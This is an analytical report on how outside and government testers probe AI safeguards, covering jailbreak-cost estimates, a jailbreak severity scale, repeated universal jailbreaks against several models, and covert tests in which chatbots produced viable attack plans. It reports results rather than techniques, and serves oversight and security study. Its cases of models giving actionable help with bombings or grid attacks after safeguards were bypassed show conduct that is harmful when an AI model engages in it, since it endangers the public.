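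Only one published outside test has examined Fable 5's safeguards as a whole since its return. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, broke known jailbreaks into their building blocks, wrote software to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical or cyber attacks, and it estimated the cost of finding one with its tools. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its technical report, gives results as of the week of 13 July, so the June classifier was probably in place. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

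This is good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards as a whole are hard to beat, at least compared with its rivals'. The dollar figure is more useful than a word like "strong" because anyone can compare it with what an attacker might be willing to spend. But the result does not show that the June fix worked, because FAR.AI was looking for universal jailbreaks, and a narrow technique like the one Anthropic described would not have counted. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI warns that its result does not certify safety and that its headline figures assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert's help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

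Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can hold against every possible prompt. Testers can establish how many hours or dollars it takes to get past a fix with the kinds of attack they tried.

### Harmless requests

A complete retest also covers requests that the classifier should let through. The tester runs a set of these on the old and new configurations and compares how many each blocks. For a cyber classifier, Anthropic's published list of benign uses would be a good source of examples, since it includes debugging, analysing logs and taking malware apart to see how it works.

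Small error rates matter here because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It blocks 99 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99 of every 100 requests it blocks are harmless. The Resilient Cyber article apparently describes one such mistake. Its author was using Fable 5 to look for recent literature on jailbreaks when a classifier switched him to Opus 4.8.

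These errors inconvenience customers, and in the long run they also affect security. A developer whose customers keep getting blocked has a strong reason to loosen the classifier later, and the testers will not have attacked the looser version.

### Grading what gets through

Some attempts will get past almost any safeguard, so testers and developers need a way to rate how serious each bypass is. In June, Anthropic proposed one that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, and breadth is how many different tasks or targets it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily someone can get hold of the technique.

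After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a fuller draft under the name Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). The four scores add up to a level between CJS-0, which is informational, and CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders may not lower the resulting level, but they may raise it, for example if the jailbreak has uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick way to block it.

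A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is graded CJS-0, regardless of other factors. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a common piece of software that came to light in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding it that month, when nothing else could, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today any security scanner finds Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that gets a model to do the same is CJS-0. By the same logic, Amazon's technique would probably be CJS-0, however easy it was to use, if Anthropic is right in concluding from its own comparison that much weaker models could do everything in the report.

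The main objection to the scale is that developers would be grading their own weaknesses. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that companies have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside red-teaming. They support CJS but want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them and coordinate the fixes. Until one exists, they would let researchers appeal to an outside expert. A company could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed off, and the overrides would appear in published statistics. Both authors have a stake in the matter, though their argument about incentives holds regardless. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper once reported a universal jailbreak to xAI and received only an automated reply.

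The draft only partly answers the objection. A public rubric gives outsiders a basis for argument, and the ban on lowering a level prevents one way of downplaying a finding. But a developer that wants a low grade can still get one by giving capability gain a low score earlier in the process, and nobody can check that score without the prompts and the model's answers. The developer's reporting rules determine whether outsiders can get these. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no confidentiality agreement, and researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. Its programme for chemical, biological and nuclear jailbreaks forbids disclosure without the company's consent, even after a fix.

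The proposal has since spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, has put forward a rating system for jailbreaks. It covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's criteria. Meserole (2026), the forum's executive director, testified to a congressional subcommittee in June that its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Putting the forum in charge makes it harder for one company to change the scale to suit itself, but the companies being assessed would still write it. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors scoring their own vulnerabilities and prefers giving the work to a body such as OWASP, a security nonprofit. Resilient Cyber's author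 is a founding member of OWASP's competing scoring project.

Even an impartial grade would not settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic modelled its severity scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which software security has had for nearly two decades. Resilient Cyber cites research that found fixing flaws in order of CVSS severity no better than picking them at random. CVSS leaves out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether attackers can reach the system that has it. The US government recently stopped using it to set repair deadlines.

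### When a validation lapses

A test result applies to the configuration the testers attacked, and developers keep changing their systems. On 7 August 2026, five weeks after Fable 5's return, Anthropic loosened the model's biology classifier. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, partly because its own assessments suggested the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the updated classifier sends about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

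Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier, rather than just changing its threshold. The weaker model that answers blocked requests also changed, from Opus 4.8 in June to Opus 5 by August.

A classifier that blocks less is not necessarily easier to bypass. Anthropic says this one has become better at telling harmless questions from risky ones, and if so, most of what it now lets through is harmless. But retraining can create unintended gaps that only a new round of attacks would find. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and on research that could be used for good or harm. It gave no block rate and did not say how hard anyone had tried to bypass the new version. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes, but reviewing rules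 does not test whether the resulting classifier withstands attacks. The announcement mentions no outside retest.

FAR.AI's July result for biological misuse therefore applies to a classifier that Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic did not specify whether CAISI's June verdict covered biology. If it did, that part of the verdict also applies to the replaced classifier. The cyber classifier is a separate system, and the August announcement reports no change to it.

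Changes can also make a product safer than the version that testers saw. Since June, Anthropic has used another layer of monitoring, in which Claude checks each conversation for signs of misuse right after it responds. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that on Fable 5 this check flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, 94% of the most serious ones, and 1% of harmless conversations. It has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. Anthropic has also used it to improve its other classifiers, and each improvement moved the product further from the configuration that CAISI tested.

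A validation can become outdated even if the developer changes nothing, because attackers get better. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which a safeguard that passed its tests in January had not faced. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* therefore recommends that developers keep estimating the risk while a model is in use, for instance by paying a bounty for new jailbreaks, and respond before the risk becomes unacceptable. In the example safety case, the developer has a month to respond, a figure that Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary.

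It is unclear who would retest a change like the one in August. FAR.AI has promised to update its leaderboard as new models come out, but this might not cover a new classifier on an old model. Anthropic promised in June to share, for independent testing, new safeguards that it builds in response to significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse. The August classifier was instead meant to block fewer harmless requests.

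## What government testers found in other cases

Fable 5 is one of several models whose developers changed the safeguards after government testers attacked them. More is public about the other models, including how the testers worked and, in some cases, how long they took to bypass the safeguards. The public record starts in summer 2025.

### ChatGPT Agent, 2025

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that can browse websites and operate a computer for its user. CAISI tested it for security flaws that would let an outsider use the agent against its user. UK AISI looked for ways a user could get forbidden biological help from the agent and from GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month later.

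CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in the released product. According to OpenAI, a sophisticated attacker could in some circumstances have used them to take over the computers the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker, and could have honestly reported this if it had stopped there. But it kept working and built an attack that succeeded about half the time.

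OpenAI did not say how long CAISI had worked or how many attempts the 50% figure was based on. A retest after OpenAI's one-day fix would have taken little effort, because CAISI already had a working attack with a known success rate. If an attack still works half the time, the chance that it fails 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so 20 failures on the fixed product would have been good evidence that the fix had stopped this attack. CAISI may well have run such a retest, but nobody has said whether it did.

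UK AISI did its work on biological misuse in repeated rounds, so retesting was part of the process. It found a set of universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitoring system and mistakes in the product's configuration that left gaps in moderation. OpenAI corrected the configuration and used the jailbreaks to measure and improve its monitors.

OpenAI wrote that, by the end, finding a universal jailbreak against the full system took sophisticated techniques and triggered a large number of moderation flags. It concluded that its monitoring would probably notice and eventually ban a real attacker. That inference is sensible, but the red-teaming did not test it directly because OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers. OpenAI's wording also implies that UK AISI was still finding universal jailbreaks in the last rounds. The safeguards had become harder to beat, but OpenAI did not give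 hours or flag counts for the first and last rounds that would show how much harder.

Reporters relied on OpenAI's account and didn't always repeat it exactly. CyberScoop wrote that OpenAI had supplied test models "stripped of any guardrails", but OpenAI had said only that it removed "certain guardrails".

### Anthropic's classifiers, 2025

Anthropic's account covers about a year of work with both government bodies, up to September 2025. The bodies attacked several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the system that detects and blocks jailbreaks on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Besides the access to models and classifier scores, Anthropic gave them documents on the safeguards' design, known weaknesses and the specific requests it wanted to block. The teams were in touch daily during the most intense periods. Anthropic did not report how many hours the testers spent.

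Government testers found several kinds of weakness, including more than one universal jailbreak. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses. One universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped that jailbreak without fixing the underlying problem. The testers had recently found another with an automated system, and Anthropic was still using that jailbreak to improve its defences when it published the account. At least one known universal jailbreak may therefore still have worked then.

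The two bodies kept receiving newer versions, so they must have attacked systems that contained earlier fixes, but Anthropic did not report the results. It wrote that it had "patched" one group of weaknesses, but a reader can't tell whether government testers had tried to exploit them again and failed or whether Anthropic's own engineers were satisfied with the fixes.

The governments confirmed only the outline of what the companies reported. The AI Security Institute wrote that both companies had given it in-depth access, including to non-public tools and details of the safeguards. NIST said the companies' posts described "concrete security improvements" that resulted from CAISI's work.

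In September 2026, Anthropic released a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, without giving UK AISI the same chance to test it first, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. UK AISI could still find problems in a later review, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

### GPT-5.5 and a fix that UK AISI could not verify

In April 2026, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. It measured the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and tried to bypass the safeguards against that use. It found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work to develop, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. UK AISI could not verify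 that the final configuration worked, because of a configuration issue in the version it had.

OpenAI published the card on 23 April. UK AISI published its own evaluation a week later, on the Thursday before Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) appeared. This is the only case here in which the tester and the developer both published accounts of the same safeguard test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported the main points of UK AISI's evaluation, most of which have a counterpart in the card.

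| | UK AISI's account, as reported by The Decoder | OpenAI's system card |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak worked on | Every malicious cyber request OpenAI flagged, including multi-step agent scenarios | Every malicious cyber query OpenAI provided, including multi-turn agent settings |
| Time to develop it | Six hours | Six hours of expert red-teaming |
| OpenAI's response | Several updates to the safety system | Several updates to the safeguards |
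| Why UK AISI could not verify the final configuration | A configuration issue "in the deployed version" | A configuration issue "in the version provided" |
| Simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Success in 2 of 10 attempts | Success in 1 of 10 attempts |
| Average success on expert-level cyber tasks | 71.4% | 66.7%, plus or minus 15.9 points |

The two accounts of the jailbreak match almost word for word, and OpenAI did not soften the finding. The capability scores differ slightly, by one success in ten runs on the simulated attack and by an amount well inside the margin of error on the expert tasks. Axios also reports 2 successes in 10 on the simulated attack, so The Decoder probably didn't make a mistake. UK AISI may have repeated some runs in the week between the two publications.

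The different wording about the configuration issue matters more. If the fault was in the deployed version, and not only in the version OpenAI provided for testing, ordinary users may have had a misconfigured safeguard too. The Decoder was paraphrasing, so "deployed" may be its own word, and OpenAI's phrase fits better with a test that began before release. Still, a reader would want to compare the tester's exact words with the developer's.

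UK AISI could not verify the fix, so the public has only the earlier finding that experts got through the safeguards in six hours, and OpenAI's statement that it has changed them since. The lack of verification is not evidence that the fix failed.

Right after the paragraph on UK AISI, OpenAI's system card describes separate campaigns by other outside red-teamers and says that the final launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks "from these campaigns". That phrase apparently does not cover UK AISI's test, which has its own heading, though a quick reader could miss this. OpenAI did not say in the card whether its own staff had rerun UK AISI's jailbreak on the final version. Its internal safety advisers found the safeguards sufficient, and OpenAI released the model.

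UK AISI has not said whether it later got a working copy and finished the test. Its list of posts contains one evaluation of GPT-5.5 and no follow-up. The summary line for that evaluation mentions only cyber capabilities, so someone skimming the list would not learn that UK AISI had also broken the safeguards.

CAISI also tested GPT-5.5's cyber and biological capabilities before release. When its cyber experts met refusals, they used a version of the model that refused less. Because this was a capability test, OpenAI's summary of CAISI's results is not evidence of whether the safeguards worked.

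### GPT-5.6: universal jailbreaks in every round

OpenAI published the system card for its next family of models, GPT-5.6, on 9 July 2026, nine days after the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Fable 5. This time, over several rounds, UK AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the system in response. The testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of the AI monitor that decides what to block. They could also see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt, which a real attacker could not.

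UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing, often within hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Some of them let the model carry out long tasks to find vulnerabilities and develop exploits. These jailbreaks also did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public tests of offensive cyber skills. That makes the finding more serious, because a jailbreak that impairs a model's reasoning is of limited use to an attacker.

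Universal jailbreaks were also the kind OpenAI most wanted to prevent. The company argues that serious cyber misuse takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, so an attacker who needs a new trick for each exchange will soon find it too much work. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker can reuse the same trick.

By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported. It did not say that UK AISI had attacked the launch version, and it said UK AISI expected more red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks. Each new round was in effect a retest of the safeguards as a whole, and they failed each time. Only OpenAI has said whether the individual jailbreaks from earlier rounds had stopped working.

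OpenAI did publish an unusually clear retest of its own. It used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the model succeeded 83.0% of the time with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI made changes. Anthropic left out this before-and-after comparison when it published its 99% figure for Fable 5. However, OpenAI was testing its own fix against an attack it had found itself, and the results do not show how well UK AISI's jailbreaks would have worked.

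Four private organisations also attacked the safeguards, starting on 3 June, and OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch. OpenAI does not expect to have found everything, and in the card it calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models".

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing UK AISI's finding, but did not make it prominent. The card opens with the six most important things to know about the release. The fifth is that safeguard testing was "more intensive than for any earlier release" and that OpenAI reproduces, mitigates and retests jailbreaks as people report them. The six do not include UK AISI's success in every round, which appears in a short passage far into a long document, after the sections on OpenAI's own red-teaming and the private testers.

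FAR.AI did not find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model of the family, in the week after the card came out, but its result and UK AISI's can both be right. FAR.AI's headline figures assume a low-effort attacker, while UK AISI's experts could watch the safeguards react to each attempt. FAR.AI also probably tested a version in which OpenAI had already dealt with the jailbreaks UK AISI reported. FAR.AI's result is more useful for judging the risk of casual misuse, and UK AISI's for judging the risk from a skilled and patient group.

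UK AISI has published nothing of its own on GPT-5.6's safeguards, though in September it posted about how OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, behaved in simulations. OpenAI wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it checks Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods. Those presumably include the ones UK AISI found, but the overview does not name any government body that repeated the check.

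### The 40-fold difference in effort

In one British comparison, developers' work on safeguards appears to have made AI systems harder to break, even though testers keep getting through. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. A red-teamer needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness against the first system. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and a newly invented universal jailbreak, about 40 times as much expert effort.

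The comparison rests on one measurement for each of two systems. The institute doesn't name them or say whether the same company made both. If different companies did, the gap may show how much more one of them spent on safeguards rather than how far the industry came in six months. The institute found that even very recent systems differ enormously, since basic, widely available jailbreaks work on some while others resist attack for many hours. It acknowledges that progress can look rapid or very slow depending on which systems and subjects one compares.

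The ratio also depends heavily on the 10-minute figure, which involved a weakness that was already public. If the red-teamer had needed an hour to find a different weakness, the same seven hours would have given a ratio of seven.

Both tests were about biological misuse, which is among the best-defended subjects. The institute often found it much easier to get past safeguards on other subjects. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 are consistent with this. On difficult test sets, its monitoring caught 94.8% of the cases it should have in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. The institute also measured only whether the model complied with harmful requests, not whether its answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

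The figure is still useful despite those limits. Seven hours of an expert's time is a real barrier for a casual attacker, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer. But even the better system was broken within a working day, as GPT-5.5 was in a different domain four months after the report came out. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system. It also found almost no relation between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack, so a developer can't assume that a newer model will be harder to break than the one it replaces.

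### Four covert tests

The tests described so far depended on the developer's cooperation. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, instead tested four chatbots covertly in spring 2026. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* is dated October 2026 and became public on 18 November.

GAO consulted experts and chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It picked the four most used chatbots as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned each to one scenario, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). GAO presents the results under randomly assigned letters, so its summary does not show which chatbot produced which result.

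All four produced a plan, each in less than 12 hours. The plans included details such as specific targets and methods, and GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that they were viable. The safeguards responded in every case by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but GAO's investigators got around them with common techniques. The headline of Dille (2026), *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, is a fair summary of the result.

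Bot Mutiny reports that company officials generally replied that they would keep improving safety. This promise did not include a fix that anyone could retest. GAO's summary does not mention a second round of tests.

GAO's four successes show that ordinary users could get a viable attack plan out of these products, and a single success was enough to show this for the product concerned. They do not show how often the safeguards fail, because GAO has only one success in one test for each chatbot. A true success rate of 5% would produce that result one time in 20, so by the usual 95% standard the test rules out only rates below 5%. Treating the four as repeated tests of a single system would raise that limit to about 47%, because 0.47 to the fourth power is roughly 0.05. But they are four different products, and no product faced both scenarios.

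Each GAO test lasted up to 12 hours, and the investigators ran into refusals and suspensions during that time. GAO's summary does not include the number of prompts. Persistent users can get past even a safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts, so GAO's result and a developer's high block rate may both be true of the same product.

A larger test by non-government researchers did measure how often chatbots help. In November and December 2025, the researchers posed as users planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings, and chatbots gave "actionable assistance" about 75% of the time, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Meta AI helped in 97% of responses and Perplexity in 100%, while Claude discouraged violence in 76%. The products vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any one of them, and it also depends on the scenarios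 the researchers chose. Calculating a rate for real misuse would require knowing what actual attackers ask and how long they persist.

GAO's tests have little direct bearing on the Fable 5 fix. They concerned physical attacks, not cyber misuse, and Fable 5 came out only in June, so the investigators probably used older Claude models. The tests do add to the record because they involved a different kind of access. GAO had the same access as any customer, and the companies had no special opportunity to prepare. UK AISI's six hours with GPT-5.5 therefore can't be compared directly with GAO's 12 hours, even apart from the difference in subject.

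### How often testers went back

There were five cooperative tests, counting the security and biological work on ChatGPT Agent separately. The developer changed its product after each one. In three of the five (OpenAI's biological safeguards, Anthropic's classifiers and GPT-5.6), government testers also attacked later versions. UK AISI tried to do this with GPT-5.5 but could not get a valid result. Nobody has said whether CAISI retested the security flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

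Much less is public about the results of the retests. OpenAI described the outcome in words for its biological safeguards, and for GPT-5.6 it reported that each round produced new universal jailbreaks. Anthropic gave no outcome. None of the five cases has published figures for how often a particular attack worked when a government tester ran it before and after the fix. UK AISI's only publication of its own about retesting a particular fix reported that the institute had been unable to finish.

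These five cases can't show how often fixes work in general, because somebody chose to publicise them. Most of CAISI's evaluations remain private, and some may include fixes that held up well. In the two cases where the outcome of later rounds is public, UK AISI was apparently still finding universal jailbreaks at the end, although the biological ones took more effort to find.

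## What makes a government tester independent

The British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes UK AISI's testing as independent and the institute's findings as a way to strengthen safeguards "in partnership with AI companies". Both descriptions can be accurate, because a tester can be independent in some respects but not others.

Government testers can run into four problems: dependence on the developer, political direction, a lack of money or skill, and limits on what they may report. The older pupils who test the school's maths tutor could face the same problems. If the developer gives them both access to the tutor and the list of exercises to try, they depend on the developer even if nobody pays them. The headteacher may have promised parents a launch date and not want bad news. The pupils may be too few or too inexperienced to find the tricks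 that matter. Or they may do the job well but be allowed to tell only the developer what they found.

### Access to the models

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can force a developer to hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that UK AISI relies on developers' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation. The American testing framework of August 2026 is also voluntary. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a way to test what models can do, so it may not cover safeguards.

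A developer that disliked a tester's findings could withhold its next model from that tester. OpenAI did not do this after UK AISI broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round of testing, and two months later the institute tested OpenAI's next model, Astra. But a tester that fears losing access may still soften its findings, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

Events in September 2026 showed that UK AISI also depends on the American government. Anthropic bypassed the institute for the first time when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 early that month, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. The company gave the model only to American organisations and said it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners.

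On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and covered Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Its stated purpose, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If so, it may explain what happened with Mythos 5.1. UK AISI did test Astra in the week OpenAI released it, but American officials may have finished reviewing it by then.

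The hold lasted 17 days. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request, so American developers could again share unreleased models with UK AISI (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that the institute would keep its early access. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

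By December the institute was again testing Anthropic's strongest models before release. On 2 December it published results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. It had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which beat its hardest simulated hacking exercise (Kovacs (2026), *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). Kovacs does not make clear whether the institute tested them before release. Either a company or the White House can take the institute's early access away again.

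### Questions, staff and computing power

Developers often supply testers with more than the model. OpenAI, for example, gave UK AISI malicious requests for its GPT-5.5 test. How much this matters depends on the result. UK AISI's jailbreak worked on all of the requests, and OpenAI's choice of them does not weaken that finding. If the safeguards had held, readers would have had to consider whether OpenAI had picked requests that its classifiers handled well. A favourable verdict, like the one Anthropic attributed to CAISI, is therefore stronger evidence if the testers wrote their own requests. Anthropic did not say who wrote them.

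Both bodies hire people who used to work for the companies. The AI Security Institute advertises that its technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on model alignment. There are few other places to learn how these systems work, and a tester who has built a classifier knows where classifiers tend to fail. But former employees may have friends at the company or hope to go back. Civil services have long handled such conflicts by making officials declare their interests and avoid cases involving a recent employer.

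Staff whom a developer lends to its tester are a harder case, because they remain on the developer's payroll. Developers already give testers a lot of their engineers' time, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. This help makes the tests more thorough, since a tester without it could spend weeks working out how the safeguards fit together. But an engineer who explains the system also influences where the testers look, and may unintentionally steer them away from a weakness he has never thought of. The risk is smaller if the developer's engineers only help set up the test, and the government's own staff choose the attacks and grade the answers.

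Computing power raises the same problem on a larger scale. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the 700,000 GPU-hours OpenAI used to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 would cost $1.4 million, about a seventh of the $10 million CAISI gets from Congress each year. CAISI could hardly afford to repeat such a search for each new model, so an offer of free computing time would be tempting.

Developers have made such gifts to other parts of government. In October 2026 a group of technology companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia contributed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission Consortium, part of a federal research programme (Wilkinson (2026), *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The gift was not for testing safeguards, but one percent of it would be $24 million, more than twice CAISI's annual appropriation. A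 tester that got most of its computing power this way could test much more thoroughly, but it would have to shrink if the donors lost interest. It would be less exposed if several companies contributed to a common pool that the government controlled, because no single developer could then cut it off for publishing an embarrassing result.

### White House control of CAISI

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns is a former Anthropic researcher, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. Chris Fall, who had held several senior science posts in government, replaced him and left after three months. Fall was therefore still in charge in June, when CAISI's researchers tested the Fable 5 fix. Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards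 office out after three months* reports that the Commerce Department gave no reason for his departure, though Axios' sources said he resigned. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been acting head since then.

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had become more directly involved. The AP story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), says that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier Reuters had described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. About six months before that, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and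 Cairncross to help manage CAISI, so White House involvement may well predate the Fable 5 dispute.

Cairncross's office also asked developers to hold new models back from the British. If the plan goes ahead, one official will help supervise the American tester and have a say in when the British tester sees the same models. That would make a second opinion from either tester less useful.

Critics told the Associated Press that the administration might politicise CAISI's work, and that its findings could be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry. So far there is more evidence of muting than of altering, since the administration reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing its reports in June. No altered finding has come to light, but few people outside government could spot one, because they would need to see the original.

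Others reply that a center closer to the president would have more prominence and perhaps more money. The Fable 5 dispute gives this reply some support. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the government took it offline, and that the results had little influence on the decision. If Transformer is right, CAISI did the analysis that Undersecretary Kessler later credited to it, but a contest among cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders settled the matter. Nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to heed CAISI's findings, so distance from the White House would not by itself give those findings more influence.

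The British case suggests that a tester can be close to political leaders without being silenced. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, yet the institute still publishes findings that embarrass developers. CAISI is in a worse position because the White House has already dismissed one director within days, and the center has no basis in law that would protect the next one. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. This would give the center some protection, and its funding would not depend on the president's favour.

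### The government's own interests

The usual argument for government testers is that they have no commercial stake. A private firm that tests models for a fee may want the developer to hire it again. CAISI's researchers earn nothing from Fable 5's sales and don't lose customers over a bad result. This is an advantage, but their employer has other interests in the models.

The US government buys AI systems, promotes the companies that make them and restricts who may use them. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that in July 2026 the administration was deciding which companies could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Tucker (2026) in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, developers were working with the White House in August on confidential safety measures while pitching ideas to keep their federal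 contracts. The mission of CAISI's parent department is to promote economic growth. Some lawmakers think this could conflict with safety testing and have discussed moving the center to the Department of Energy, State or War. But the Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so moving CAISI there would not free it of ties to developers.

A developer always wants its product to look safe, so its bias is at least predictable, whereas a government's preferences can change within weeks. When Commerce cut off Fable 5 on 12 June, evidence of weak safeguards would have supported its decision. By the end of the month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles had pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, and evidence of strong safeguards would have helped that effort. Anthropic announced CAISI's verdict on the day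 the controls ended.

That timing is a reason for caution, but the content of the verdict makes it more credible. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers called both the old safeguards and the new one extraordinarily strong, which was awkward for a department that had just treated the old ones as too weak to leave in foreign hands. Researchers trying to please their superiors would more likely have said that the old safeguards were poor and the new one fixed the problem. The administration's reported dislike of Anthropic also makes the praise harder to explain as a favour. Both points assume that Anthropic reported the researchers' views accurately.

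Britain has its own interests, since it wants to keep seeing the American companies' models but has no legal power over those companies. UK AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not trying to impose requirements on developers. That position is sensible for a body without regulatory powers, but it also helps keep developers willing to cooperate.

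### Money and skill

CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to the Associated Press. Transformer counts about $15 million for CAISI this year, including half of a two-year loan of $10 million from a federal technology fund, and puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times as much. Both estimates imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

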